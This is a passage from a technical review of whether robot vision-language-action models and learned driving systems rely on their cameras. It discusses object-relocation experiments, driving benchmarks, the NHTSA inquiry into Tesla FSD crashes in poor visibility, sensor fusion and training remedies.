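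Zhang and colleagues separated these explanations by keeping the scene the same and requesting a different object. A policy that follows the scene should still go to the original task's location, while one that has learned a place for each word should go to where the newly requested object stood in its own training scenes, even if it isn't there now. Of the six VLAs they tested, OpenVLA-OFT and two smaller models, SmolVLA and TurboVLA, followed the scene. π0 and π0-FAST went to the place associated with the word, as π0.5 usually did.

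π0.5 is the puzzling case because it can often locate the object. The researchers measured attention from the object's name to different parts of the image. When they moved a wine bottle, the share of π0.5's attention on the bottle's new location rose from 0% to 30%. PaliGemma, the vision-language model on which all three π models are based, showed a similar shift. π0 and π0-FAST had lost it during their general robot training, before anyone trained them on LIBERO.

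The instruction can reach π0.5's actions through the image or directly. On the image route, the network's representation of each part of the picture incorporates the words of the instruction, and the part of the model that generates actions then reads that representation. This is how the word "soup" can become linked to the soup's current location. On the direct route, the action-generating part reads the words without going through the image, so it can act on what it learned about the word "soup" in training, regardless of where the soup is now.

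The researchers blocked one route at a time and left the images and the instruction unchanged. Blocking the route through the image ended the reaches to the moved object, so the model had been using the location it found. Blocking the direct route raised those reaches from 29 to 64 in 200 and almost halved the returns to the old place. The route through the image was therefore directing the arm to the object's new place, while the direct route was directing it to the old one. In two of the five tasks, the new place was also the usual place of another object, so the researchers left reaches there out of these counts. With those included, the unmodified model reached the object 42 times.

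Ordinary testing would not reveal this conflict. When the direct route was blocked but every object was in its usual place, π0.5 still reached the right object in 199 of 200 attempts. Both routes lead to the same spot in training, so training does little to favor the one that uses the image.

But even without the direct route, the arm missed the moved object in 136 of 200 attempts. Distance seems to be part of the explanation. In another test, the researchers moved three objects in LIBERO Goal by different distances and left their old places empty. The table shows how often the gripper closed first on the target:

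| Distance moved | π0.5 | π0-FAST | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 cm | 100% | 80% | 42.5% | 5% |
| 20 to 30 cm | 55% | 50% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Over 30 cm | 24% | 3% | 0% | 0% |

The two shorter ranges had 40 episodes each and the longest had 100. Even π0, whose attention doesn't follow a moved object, reached some objects that had been moved only a short distance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these models use the image mostly for local corrections. In π0.5, the attention from the action-generating part to the target weakens as the gripper gets farther from it, especially in the wrist camera's view. An arm heading for the object's old position can therefore correct its path if the object is nearby, but the image does little to redirect it if the object is on the other side of the table.

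The same model can also fail for different reasons with different objects. For soup and butter, π0.5's attention picked out the requested item, and strengthening the route through the image while suppressing the direct one helped the arm reach it. For barbecue sauce, the attention showed little preference for the right bottle, and the correction did not help. The unmodified model reached the moved milk carton in none of 50 attempts, and the corrected one in 46. Watching the original arm miss these objects would not have shown which of them the model had located.

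### Checking that the object is there

Checking for a missing object also requires the arm to hold back a movement that the scene and the instruction both suggest. LIBERO's demonstrations show people completing tasks, so they include no examples of stopping because the object is absent. We would expect such training to produce the grasp at the empty spot where the salad dressing used to stand.

Instructions that don't match the scene rarely stop these models either. *Restoring Linguistic Grounding in VLA Models via Train-Free Attention Recalibration* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested them with impossible instructions, such as picking up a white bowl when the only bowls were black. In LIBERO Spatial, π0, π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT completed the original task in 90.4%, 96.2% and 97.8% of attempts. They did about as well when the instruction named an impossible position, such as under an object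 instead of on it. The white bowl is a debatable test, since a helpful person might also assume that the speaker meant the black one, but a wrong position is harder to excuse this way.

The findings on hidden objects appear to conflict. In the LIBERO-VPro tests described earlier, masking the target hardly affected π0.5's success. In *VLA-Trace*, painting the background over the target cut the same model's success by 76 percentage points on average. The type of mask may matter, because a plain patch hides what an object is but can still mark where it is, while painted background removes both clues. What the tester counts also matters, because an arm can reach the right area by habit, but closing the gripper accurately on an invisible object is much harder. An arm may reach for something it cannot see and still fail the task, which would fit both the grasp at thin air and the drop in *VLA-Trace*.

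### How much of this holds on real arms?

Nearly all these numbers come from simulation, and most are for models adapted to LIBERO's narrow set of demonstrations. The same base models might rely less on habit after training on more varied scenes. Objects also look different in simulated camera images than in real ones, which could make a model better or worse at locating them.

Grant and colleagues ran one of the few physical tests in which someone moved the object. They trained π0.5 on seven tabletop tasks with a UR10e industrial arm, and it succeeded in 160 of 210 attempts. They then recorded activations from the late layers of the part of the model that generates actions during one task, and copied them in, step by step, while the model faced another task. The arm performed the recorded task in 26 of 26 trials when they copied in one direction between the two tasks and in 18 of 26 when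 they copied in the other. It never did so without copying. When they moved the recorded task's object 10 to 15 centimetres, the arm with copied activations went to the old position in all 50 trials and closed its gripper on air or on whatever was there.

The same intervention worked in 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes with π0.5, but in only 52.1% with SmolVLA and 57.0% with NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5. Grant and colleagues infer that the late layers contain a movement tied to fixed coordinates, which they say explains why VLAs fail when objects move. The evidence for this inference is weaker. A policy that found the cup in every image and passed its coordinates to the late layers would behave the same way in this test, because the copied activations replace whatever the model has just worked out from the camera. The real arm also did go to the moved object when no activations were copied.

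That success need not contradict the simulated failures, because a shift of 10 to 15 centimetres is within the range where π0.5 reached every target in simulation. In the LIBERO-VPro trials on a real arm, π0.5 nearly always failed when another object stood in the target's usual place. Both results fit a policy that corrects its reach for a small shift but reaches for whatever is in the target's usual place. However, the two sets of trials used different arms, tasks and training data, and the second involved only a few attempts. Repeating the distance test on a real arm, with shifts of more than 30 centimetres and the target's old place sometimes empty and sometimes occupied, would show whether the simulated pattern holds.

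## Do learned driving systems use their cameras, and can they tell when the view is poor?

Learned driving systems use their cameras, but the usual tests are a poor measure of how much. In ordinary traffic, a car's speed and recent path predict most of what it will do next, so a model can score well while making little use of the image. Much of the public evidence on whether these systems detect that their view has become poor comes from crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance system.

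### Why planners without cameras scored so well

Doubts about whether learned driving systems use their cameras began with tests on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded city driving. Researchers use it to compare planners, the programs that choose a car's path. In 2023, Zhai and colleagues found that a planner given only the car's speed and recent path could match planners that used cameras. Li and colleagues studied the problem further in *Is Ego Status All You Need?* (2024), where "ego status" means data on the car's own motion.

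Open-loop scoring largely explains this. The planner predicts a path from a recorded moment, and the tester measures how far that path is from the human driver's, typically one, two and three seconds later. The predictions never move the car. Each new prediction starts from where the human drove, so small errors can't build up into a drift across the lane.

The recording also reveals part of what the model must predict, because a falling speed shows that the driver has already begun to slow down. Relying on this cue is the causal confusion described earlier, and it raises the model's open-loop score.

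Most recorded driving is also uneventful. Schäfer, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe nuScenes as biased towards routine driving. To get a balanced set for *EgoDyn-Bench*, they had to search nuScenes for rare manoeuvres and add simulated ones. Averaging over mostly routine scenes can hide a dangerous error. Suppose a planner without a camera is 0.30 metres off in 99 scenes out of 100. In the last scene, the human driver brakes for a pedestrian at 2 metres per second squared, but the planner predicts constant speed. Its path is then 1, 4 and 9 metres too long at 1, 2 and 3 seconds, or 4.7 metres on average. The mean error over all 100 scenes rises only to 0.34 metres, although the car would probably have hit the pedestrian.

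### Removing the image from a driving model

He and colleagues ran both kinds of test on Impromptu-VLA, an openly available VLA with 3 billion parameters. The model receives one front-camera image and a text prompt that describes the car's motion, including the last three seconds. The researchers altered the images without retraining the model. For the closed-loop test, they used NeuroNCAP, which simulates hazards such as a stationary vehicle in the car's path. They ran each scenario 30 times and scored any run in which the car left the road as zero.

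| Camera input | Mean path error (open loop) | Safety score (closed loop) | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear image | 0.311 m | 1.555 | 76.6% |
| No image | 0.333 m | 1.328 | 79.3% |
| Image shrunk by 50%, then enlarged | 0.316 m | 1.473 | 78.0% |
| Image shrunk by 75%, then enlarged | 0.318 m | 1.132 | 83.9% |
| Image shrunk by 90%, then enlarged | 0.319 m | 1.066 | 85.0% |
| Large blocks of the encoded image shuffled | 0.325 m | 1.680 | 73.1% |

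He and colleagues conclude that the image matters more when the model actually drives, because removing it changed the safety score by 14.6% but the path error by only 7.1%. This is plausible, but the two percentages don't establish it because they are changes in different quantities. The closed-loop collision rate rose from 76.6% to 79.3% without the image, a relative increase of only 3.5%.

The high collision rate with clear images is a bigger problem for the inference. A model that already crashes in three out of four runs has little room to do worse when it can't see. Having the image reduced collisions by fewer than 3 per 100 runs. The model may have ignored the hazards, misread them, or braked too weakly, and the score can't distinguish between these. The same test would be far more informative on a model that usually avoids the hazards.

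Some of the differences may also be due to chance. Randomly dropping half the pieces of the encoded image lowered the score by 12.4%, but dropping 90% lowered it by only 10.2%. With a method that tries to keep the most important pieces, the score fell by 17.4% when half were dropped and 6.4% when 90% were. If the score cleanly measured dependence on the image, losing more of the image should lower it more. The published tables give no margins of error, so the 8.0% gain from shuffling blocks could be noise rather than a sign of more cautious driving.

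The results for blurred images are more convincing. The score fell further with each increase in blur, and the strongest blur lowered it by 31.5%, more than twice the drop with no image. A model that ignored its camera could not have driven worse with a blurred image than with none, so Impromptu-VLA does use its image. A bad image can also mislead it, possibly because a blurred hazard looks like empty road. This barely showed in open-loop scoring, where the strongest blur increased the path error by only 8 millimetres compared with clear images.

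Closed-loop testing alone is not enough, however. Song and colleagues' blind model scored as well as the sighted one in closed-loop driving on nuPlan. The scenes must also contain something that can't be predicted from the car's speed, history and route. The pedestrians that Theodoridis and colleagues inserted into real footage met that condition, although the researchers scored single plans and did not let the car drive on. Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the pedestrians far more strongly than AutoVLA did, so a result for Impromptu-VLA can't be assumed to hold for other learned driving systems.

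### Can a model see how its own car is moving?

A driving model that gets its speed as text has little need to estimate it from the video, but it still needs to interpret motion in the images to judge what other vehicles are doing. Suppose a car ahead is 45 metres away and the model's car is travelling at 15 metres per second. If the car ahead is parked, it will look one and a half times as large a second later. If it is moving in the same direction at the same speed, its size in the image won't change. The model can distinguish these cases only by comparing frames and allowing for its own car's movement.

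Schäfer and colleagues tested the second half of that skill. They collected 1,000 three-second clips, half from nuScenes and half from a simulator, and asked 14 questions about each, such as which way the car turned and whether it braked hard. A program worked out the correct answers from recorded speed, acceleration and rotation. The researchers scored the models by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates for each possible answer. If the car goes straight in 90% of clips, a model that always answers "straight" is right 90% of the time, but its balanced accuracy over "left", "right" and "straight" is 33%.

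The results for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose vision-language model with about 8 billion parameters, show how little it gained from the video:

| What the model received | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| No images and no motion data | 33.5% |
| One still image | 37.0% |
| Ten frames in random order | 39.0% |
| Ten frames in the right order | 38.9% |
| Text summary of the motion, no images | 59.6% |
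| The same text summary and ten frames | 54.7% |
| Text listing speed, acceleration and rotation over time, and ten frames | 62.2% |

Scrambling the order of the frames made no difference, so the model was not using the changes from one frame to the next. It seems to have guessed from what the scene looked like, as a person might guess from a photograph of a motorway that the car is going fast.

The frames contained the information. A classical program that tracks points from image to image to calculate the camera's movement scored 63.8% on the six questions it could answer. On the same six, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 52.3%, GPT-5.1 55.1% and Gemini 3 Pro 59.6%. Training on driving did not help much. Impromptu-VLA scored 37.8% from video, and 52.1% when it also received the text summary.

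In Schäfer and colleagues' tests, adding images lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's score by 4.9 points when the text stayed the same. This strengthens their suspicion that the images can interfere with the answer. They report a 2.6-point gain from adding images and conclude that the images contributed almost nothing, but that comparison also replaced a summary with more detailed text.

The better results with text than with video are less surprising, because the text summary includes the car's average and highest speed. A model can answer whether the car was slow almost by reading a number. The benchmark also measures answers, and Schäfer and colleagues say that it does not measure closed-loop driving. A model might steer correctly using visual motion that it cannot describe in words. Still, a model that can't use the order of frames would have trouble recognising a stationary car, which may partly explain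 why the Alpamayo models usually failed to do so.

According to Schäfer and colleagues, an earlier question-and-answer benchmark for driving, DriveBench, showed that some models kept answering from text alone, relying on expectations learned from language.

### What happened when Tesla's cameras could not see well

In the blurring experiment, a poor image was more dangerous than no image for one weak model in simulation. On public roads, the best-documented cases involve Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance system, which steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver supervises. FSD uses only cameras to detect what is ahead. Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, and introduced software meant to recognise when the cameras' view has degraded and alert the driver.

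The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened investigation PE24031 in October 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in which a Tesla entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD switched on. One of the cars struck and killed a pedestrian. NHTSA was initially examining the broad question of whether FSD could detect poor visibility and respond to it properly.

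By March 2026, NHTSA had counted nine crashes and one death, and it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) defines the suspected defect as a failure to detect a degraded view and to warn the driver appropriately. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

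An alert one second before impact is almost useless, because a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react will hit the obstacle before starting to brake. At 30 metres per second (108 kilometres per hour), the car travels 45 metres during that reaction time, then needs another 64 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 metres per second squared.

Tesla began work on an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal November 2023 crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it, but an earlier alert does not guarantee that a driver would have avoided the crash. NHTSA is also concerned about the updated software, and in March it did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

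According to NHTSA, Tesla also described another solution to glare during an April 2025 earnings call, a "direct photon-counting" capability that it said eliminates the degradation glare causes. Outsiders can't easily check this claim. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) asked NHTSA to keep marked parts of a presentation on the technique secret. Even if the claim is right, it covers only glare. Fog and dust scatter light before it reaches the camera, and a better reading of the light that does arrive can recover only part of what they hide.

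NHTSA's investigation is better evidence of how FSD fails than of how often it does. Nine crashes among millions of cars are not enough to tell whether FSD is more or less dangerous in fog than a human driver, because the comparison also requires the distance each has driven in fog. The crash count is itself uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting.

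NHTSA is examining six more incidents that may be related. On 2 July 2026 it sent Tesla a detailed list of questions that could serve as a model for disclosure, with answers due by 12 August. By early December there had been no reports of a recall or of NHTSA closing the case. Chakraborty (2026), drawing on a Reuters report, writes that an engineering analysis is required before NHTSA can seek a recall. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* gives 18 months as the usual limit for this stage, which would put the deadline in September 2027.

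### Failing to notice a poor view is different from neglecting a clear one

In sensor neglect, a policy ignores relevant information that its cameras capture, whereas in thick fog the cameras may not capture that information at all. Suppose two scenes differ only in whether a lorry is stopped ahead. If fog hides the lorry completely, the cameras produce the same images in both scenes, and no policy could respond to the difference, however well it used its cameras.

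The camera still shows that visibility is poor, and the system should respond by slowing down, warning the driver, or both. If visibility is 50 metres and the car must rely on the driver described above to brake, it should be travelling at no more than about 65 kilometres per hour. A policy that drove on exactly as before would look robust, but its failure to adjust would be a fault.

The crash summaries alone do not rule out neglect, because a system that made little use of its cameras would also drive through fog at full speed. A tester could distinguish neglect from a failure to allow for poor visibility by replaying the same approach in simulation without the fog. If the car then brakes for the vehicle ahead, it was using its cameras and failed to allow for the poor view. If it still drives on, it neglected or misread a clear image. A third run, with fog and an empty road, would show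 whether the car slows for poor visibility itself. Electrek mentions a separate NHTSA investigation of 58 incidents in which FSD broke traffic rules, for example by running red lights. In those cases, the system may have neglected a clear view or misread it.

Recognising a poor view is hard partly because poor views are rare. If a detector catches 95% of degraded moments and raises a false alarm in 1% of clear ones, and the view is degraded one moment in a thousand, more than nine alarms in ten will be false. Drivers soon learn to ignore such a warning, and the manufacturer has a reason to raise the threshold or make the warning less intrusive. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024, and the regulator has asked the company why.

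A softer warning works only if the driver is already watching the road, and NHTSA's letter lists public statements that could encourage drivers not to. In one, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied to a post about FSD's difficulties in fog, rain and direct sunlight by writing that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". NHTSA notes that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired the system or that they needed to intervene.

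### Cameras alone, or cameras with radar or lidar?

Musk's main argument for using cameras alone is that conflicting data from different sensors confuse the system, which he considers riskier than relying on one kind of sensor. This summary of his position comes from *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), an AI-generated article on a Chinese finance site. According to the article, Tesla built a high-precision radar and fitted it to some Model S and Model X cars, then dropped it because it lowered the overall signal-to-noise ratio. Tesla instead relies on training its vision models with data from its large fleet. The article also says that version 15 of FSD, released in November 2026, adjusts the car's speed control for bad weather, which is the right kind of response if it works.

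The argument about noise can be correct, but it depends on how the system combines the sensors. Imagine that a camera measures the distance to the car ahead with a typical error of 2 metres in clear weather and 20 metres in fog, while a radar's typical error is 4 metres in both. The errors are independent, and the system averages the two readings, giving more weight to the one it considers more accurate, as a Kalman filter does:

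| Method | Typical error in clear weather | Typical error in fog |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 2.0 m | 20 m |
| Both, with the right weights for the conditions | 1.8 m | 3.9 m |
| Both, with clear-weather weights at all times | 1.8 m | 16 m |
| Both, with the radar's error wrongly set to 1 m and the camera's to 2 m | 3.2 m | 5.1 m |

The last row supports Musk's point for clear weather, because giving the radar too much weight makes the estimate worse than the camera's alone. Real radars can also report false obstacles. Older car radars measure height poorly, so an overhead bridge may look like a stopped vehicle and cause needless braking. In fog, however, even the overweighted radar cuts the error to a quarter of the camera's alone.

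The third row matters more for this dispute. A car that has a radar but doesn't detect the fog keeps relying on its camera and gains little. But the radar also helps the car detect fog, because the two readings should differ by about 4.5 metres in clear weather and differ by about 20 metres in this fog. A gap that large can itself serve as a warning, as in the residual tests described earlier. With only two sensors, the car may not be able to tell which reading is wrong, but it can slow down while it finds out. A car with cameras alone has to judge the quality of its view from the same images that the fog has degraded.

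Electrek reports that Tesla removed radar against the advice of its own engineers, who similarly warned that the environment could interfere with cameras. According to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), which retells another Electrek report, Musk later conceded in a private message that high-resolution radar with vision would be better than vision alone, but said that no satisfactory radar was available. NHTSA has also obtained an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to what the company understood about the limits of vision alone. The title is suggestive but not conclusive, because the regulator's letter does not describe the document's contents.

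Many Chinese carmakers have instead added lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser light. 试驾备忘录 reports that a unit now costs on the order of a thousand yuan and that some cars priced around 100,000 yuan have one, so cost is a weaker objection than it used to be. Lidar supplies its own light, so it works well in darkness and usually in glare, but fog and dust scatter its beam much as they scatter daylight. Radar waves are thousands of times longer and pass through fog and dust with much less loss, which makes radar better suited than lidar to the conditions in the nine crashes.

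Adding a radar doesn't guarantee that a learned driving model will use it. In recordings made mostly in good weather, the camera images already contain nearly all the information the radar could provide, so training does little to make the model depend on the radar. The model could therefore ignore a working radar in fog.

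## Can training make a robot heed its sensors?

Training can make a robot's actions depend more on its cameras. The most direct method is to vary the demonstrations until a robot acting from habit would fail. But this doesn't always work, and the evidence for other remedies is weaker because their developers mostly report task success, which can rise without any sensor gaining influence over the robot's actions. Some remedies strengthen the robot's response to instructions rather than to its cameras, and two train it to act without images.

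### Varying where objects stand

*CaPtain* (2026) measured how variety in training scenes affects a model's use of images. Its models mark a target by giving its pixel coordinates. In LIBERO's standard starting scenes, an object's position has a standard deviation of only about 1.4 centimetres. Models fine-tuned mostly on those scenes assigned the same coordinates just as high a probability when the researchers swapped in a different image, so the models were inferring the position from the task. When the training scenes had a spread of about 15 centimetres, the coordinates did depend on the image. The researchers also varied the lighting, camera pose and materials, so the wider spread may not explain the whole change.

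Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026), in *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, had much less success with variety. They trained SmolVLA to grasp a named object from among five in simulation. They repeated this with wider and wider placements, and tested each policy on the kind of layout it had trained on:

| Where each object could stand | Grasped the right object | Grasped any object | Ended within 5 cm of the right object |
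|---|---|---|---|
| Its own 4 × 6 cm region | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Its own 8 × 12 cm region | 37% | 48% | 93% |
| Its own 12 × 16 cm region | 41% | 50% | 100% |
| Anywhere in a 35 × 50 cm area | 2% | 12% | 4% |

In the last row, raising the number of demonstrations from 10,000 to 100,000 made no meaningful difference. The task was possible, because the programs that produced the demonstrations succeeded at least 85% of the time, though those programs received the objects' exact positions.

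In the third row, SmolVLA did use its cameras. If objects were spread evenly over a 12 by 16 centimetre region, a policy that always aimed for the middle would end within 5 centimetres of the object only about 41% of the time. SmolVLA seems to have learned which region to go to and used the image to correct its reach, much as π0.5 did with objects moved a short distance.

In another test, each object appeared in three of five small regions during training. SmolVLA grasped the right object in 44% of attempts when the object was in one of its three training regions, below the 90% in the first row. It never grasped the right object when that object was in one of the other two regions, although other objects had been there in training. So the added variety did not teach SmolVLA to handle new combinations of object and region. The model in *RageVLA* nearly always coped with swapped objects after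 training on varied data, so this failure isn't inevitable.

Varying the robot's own path during training can also help, because a robot that has drifted off course needs its camera to recover. *VIRGO* (2026) trained controllers for a humanoid that handles large boxes, then used them as teachers for a policy with cameras. Randomising the paths raised one teacher's success rate from 34.4% to 77.4%, although the test used randomised paths like those it had trained on. In one comparison, the finished policy recovered after a disturbance, while a version without vision continued its planned motion and left the fallen box behind.

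Randomisation removes only the cues that the designers thought of. *D²-VLA* (2026) balanced factors such as the colour of a cue and which side the target appeared on, but warns that balancing them does not rule out every other visual or behavioural cue.

### Hiding the main camera during training

Jiang and colleagues designed MaskVLA to stop a policy from memorising movements tied to its main camera's view. The method blacks out that camera in a random 10% of training steps and leaves the wrist cameras on, so in those steps the policy can lower its error only by using the other inputs. All cameras are on when the robot operates.

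The researchers trained MaskVLA on 50 clean demonstrations per task, then tested it in similar scenes and in scenes with textures, lighting and clutter absent from its training. It succeeded 84.5% of the time in the clean scenes and 75% in the altered ones, compared with 71% and 55% for ordinary fine-tuning of OpenVLA-OFT.

Three quarters of the average gain in the altered scenes came from one of the four tasks, stacking three bowls, where success rose from 6% to 66%. The 75% average uses the best masking rate for each task, though a single rate of 10% for all four gives 74%. Blacking out the camera in 20% of steps lowered success to 50%, below the result without masking.

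It is less clear that the policy now uses its wrist cameras more. The evidence is a set of heat maps, and when the main image goes black, the policy still receives the arms' joint angles as well as the wrist views, so it could be relying on the joint angles instead. Testing the policy before and after this training, with its wrist images replaced by those from another episode, would show whether the wrist images had gained influence over its actions.

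### Rewarding actions that depend on the instruction

LangForce (formerly BayesianVLA) targets neglect of the instruction, which training encourages when the scene already gives away the task. Lian and colleagues therefore add a reward for actions that the image alone would not predict:

reward = log [π(a | v, l) / p(a | v)]

Here π(a | v, l) is the probability of action a given the image v and the instruction l, and p(a | v) is its probability given the image alone. If the instruction raises an action's probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the reward is log 3, or about 1.1. If the instruction doesn't change the probability, the reward is zero.

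One network estimates both probabilities in two passes. It reads its input in order and condenses the information needed for the action into 64 special tokens. In the first pass, these tokens come before the instruction, so they can hold information only from the image. In the second, they come after the instruction and can hold information from both. The robot uses only the second pass in operation, so the method does not slow it down.

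By Bayes' rule, the reward also equals log p(l | a, v) − log p(l | v), which measures how much the action a helps to predict the instruction l when the image v is already known. LangForce trains on an approximation of this form, but takes its stand-in for the action from the image-only pass. That stand-in can't add any information about the instruction to what the image already provides, so it is unclear why the term helps.

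It did help in SimplerEnv, a simulation that looks quite different from the real recordings used for training. The success rate was 55.2% for the original model, 57.5% with the special tokens, 61.3% with both passes but no reward term, and 66.5% with the full method. The average on LIBERO, which measures ordinary performance, also rose from 96.5% to 98.4%.

None of this shows that the robot uses its camera better, and a method that penalises what the image alone predicts might even make it use the camera less well. *APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared LangForce with π0.5 and with its own method on LIBERO-PRO. That method first trains the action-generating part on images and actions without the language instruction, then adds the instruction.

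| Change to the test | π0.5 | LangForce | APT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects moved, Spatial | 20% | 11% | 62% |
| Objects moved, Object | 17% | 10% | 24% |
| Objects moved, Goal | 38% | 4% | 10% |
| Different object requested, Spatial | 1% | 48% | 62% |
| Different object requested, Object | 1% | 10% | 17% |
| Different object requested, Goal | 0% | 11% | 20% |

LangForce did better than π0.5 when the request changed and worse when the objects moved. Xu and colleagues suggest that LangForce relies so heavily on language that it suppresses the visual cues needed for a new layout. This is plausible, but LangForce and π0.5 are built on different pretrained models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the reward. Testing LangForce's base model with and without the reward would isolate that effect. The 0% for π0.5 is also doubtful, because the corrected evaluation mentioned earlier found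 21.2%.

### Amplifying the difference an input makes

Counterfactual Action Guidance works while the robot is running. Fang and colleagues compute one action with the instruction and one without it, then exaggerate the difference:

a = a₀ + ω(a₁ − a₀)

Here a₀ is the action without the instruction, a₁ is the action with it, and ω sets the strength. Suppose the familiar object is on the left and the requested one on the right. Without the instruction, the policy would move the hand 4 centimetres left (−4). With it, the hand would move 1 centimetre left (−1), which is still the wrong way. With ω = 1.5, the result is

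−4 + 1.5 × (−1 + 4) = 0.5

so the hand moves half a centimetre right. With ω = 1 the policy behaves as before, and with ω = 3 the hand moves 5 centimetres right, which may be too far. Fang and colleagues did find that too much guidance made the movements less accurate. They used 1.5 for π0.5 and 3 for OpenVLA-OFT, which depended less on its instructions.

Guidance raised π0.5's success rate from 13.2% to 16.8% on LIBERO-CF, where the instruction conflicts with the familiar task. A version that takes a₀ from a separate model trained without instructions reached 21.7%. On a real arm, that version raised the average success rate by 17.2 points and preserved performance on well-practised tasks. Computing each batch of actions took about 1.7 times as long.

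If the instruction has no effect on the robot's action, guidance can't create one, because a₁ − a₀ is zero and so is any multiple of it. In an experiment on a real robot arm with no demonstrations of four alternative tasks, guidance raised success on one of them from three in ten to eight in ten, but success on the other three stayed at zero.

The same idea can strengthen the camera's influence. *Policy Contrastive Decoding for Robotic Foundation Models* (2025) compares the policy's output for the real image with its output when the relevant object is masked, and amplifies the difference. In a simulated drawer-opening task, this raised OpenVLA's success rate from 23.3% to about 35%. The method targets the dependence that the moved-cup test measures, but it needs another program to find the object. If that program picks the wrong object, the method amplifies the wrong response.

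### Learning to move without images

In *LA4VLA*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) first train a model without images. They cut existing demonstrations into about 33,000 short movements, each with a simple description such as "move upward", and the model learns to produce these movements from the description and the robot's own state. It then trains on complete tasks with camera images.

Ordinary training can give the image too much influence over a robot's movements. In one test, pairing an instruction to move one way with an image from a movement the other way cut the share of movements in the instructed direction from 98% to 35%. After training without images, a model moved in the instructed direction 99% of the time with its cameras masked. But that test came before the final training with cameras, so it does not show how much the finished policy relies on each input.

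The finished policies did well, including on a real arm. The last two columns average two real tasks, pressing a button and placing a drink, with 20 trials each:

| Initial training | MetaWorld (simulated) | LIBERO | Real arm, clear images | Real arm, noisy images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7% | 92.9% | 50% | 27.5% |
| With images | 79.8% | 94.4% | 52.5% | 42.5% |
| Without images | 83.0% | 95.3% | 90% | 67.5% |
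| Both kinds mixed | 87.5% | 95.8% | 82.5% | 70% |

The researchers conclude that training without images makes a policy more robust to noise. However, noise lowered that policy's score by 22.5 points, as much as it did for the policy with no initial training, so its higher score under noise mostly reflects a higher score before noise was added. The drop is reassuring in one way, since noise would not have hurt a policy that did not use its cameras.

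The policy could still have relied on habit in the real tasks. Each task started from the same scene whatever the target, so if the buttons were always in the same places, the policy could have learned one movement per instruction. The same kind of link between a word and a place drew π0.5 towards objects' old positions. Moving the buttons would show whether the policy had learned fixed movements.

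### Carrying on when a camera fails

Hiding an input during training can teach a policy to act without it. Fang and colleagues found this when they fine-tuned π0.5 with the language instruction randomly removed and used the resulting model for both halves of their guidance formula. On one set of tasks, the arm touched the requested object in 9.5% of attempts, compared with 39.3% for the ordinary model without guidance.

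*Learning to Act Under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes MINT, a method that trains a robot to finish its task if a camera fails. In 40% of training episodes, MINT withholds images from the wrist camera, the cameras that view the whole scene, or all of them. The policy receives a signal that a view is missing. During operation, MINT can also temporarily fill in a predicted view, as long as the prediction passes certain checks.

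The table gives results for NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 on 18 simulated kitchen tasks. Every row except the top one includes only scenes the model could solve with every camera working. The middle column shows a control model that had the same amount of extra training with all views present and also used predicted views.

| Cameras lost, and when | Original | Control | MINT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 53.2% | 54.4% |
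| Wrist, 30% of the way through | 16.5% | 29.4% | 45.7% |
| Scene cameras, 30% of the way through | 24.7% | 31.6% | 50.4% |
| All, 30% of the way through | 4.8% | 7.9% | 14.7% |
| All, 60% of the way through | 12.4% | 27.9% | 36.9% |

MINT did not reduce ordinary performance, though the control shows that most of its gain in the top row came from the extra training. The failures in the test also resembled those in training, where lasting camera losses began between 30% and 70% of the way through an episode.

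This tolerance is useful when a cable drops a few frames while the arm is halfway to a shelf, but dangerous when the cameras stay dark and someone may have reached into the cabinet the arm is closing. The benchmark gives no credit for stopping. Its score for a task averages ordinary success with the share of that success kept under each of nine camera failures. A policy that never uses its cameras and succeeds half the time would score (0.5 + 9 × 1)/10 = 0.95, while one that always succeeds with its cameras and stops safely whenever it loses one would score (1 + 9 × 0)/10 = 0.10. The paper defends this choice by arguing that "remaining unaffected by its removal is itself evidence of robustness".

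Because MINT marks a missing camera explicitly, a single network could learn both to depend on a working camera and to manage without a failed one. The same signal could trigger a stop. MINT already withdraws its predicted scene views after at most 64 control steps, or 3.2 seconds, but the arm then continues without them. A designer could make the arm stop at that point instead, or sooner near people.

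Neither MINT nor LA4VLA tests whether the trained policy relies less on working cameras. A tester could check by running the moved-cup test before and after the training, with all the cameras on. If the response shrank, that would mean the robot tolerates camera loss partly because it relies less on sight.

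## Can disregard of a sensor be detected while the robot is working?

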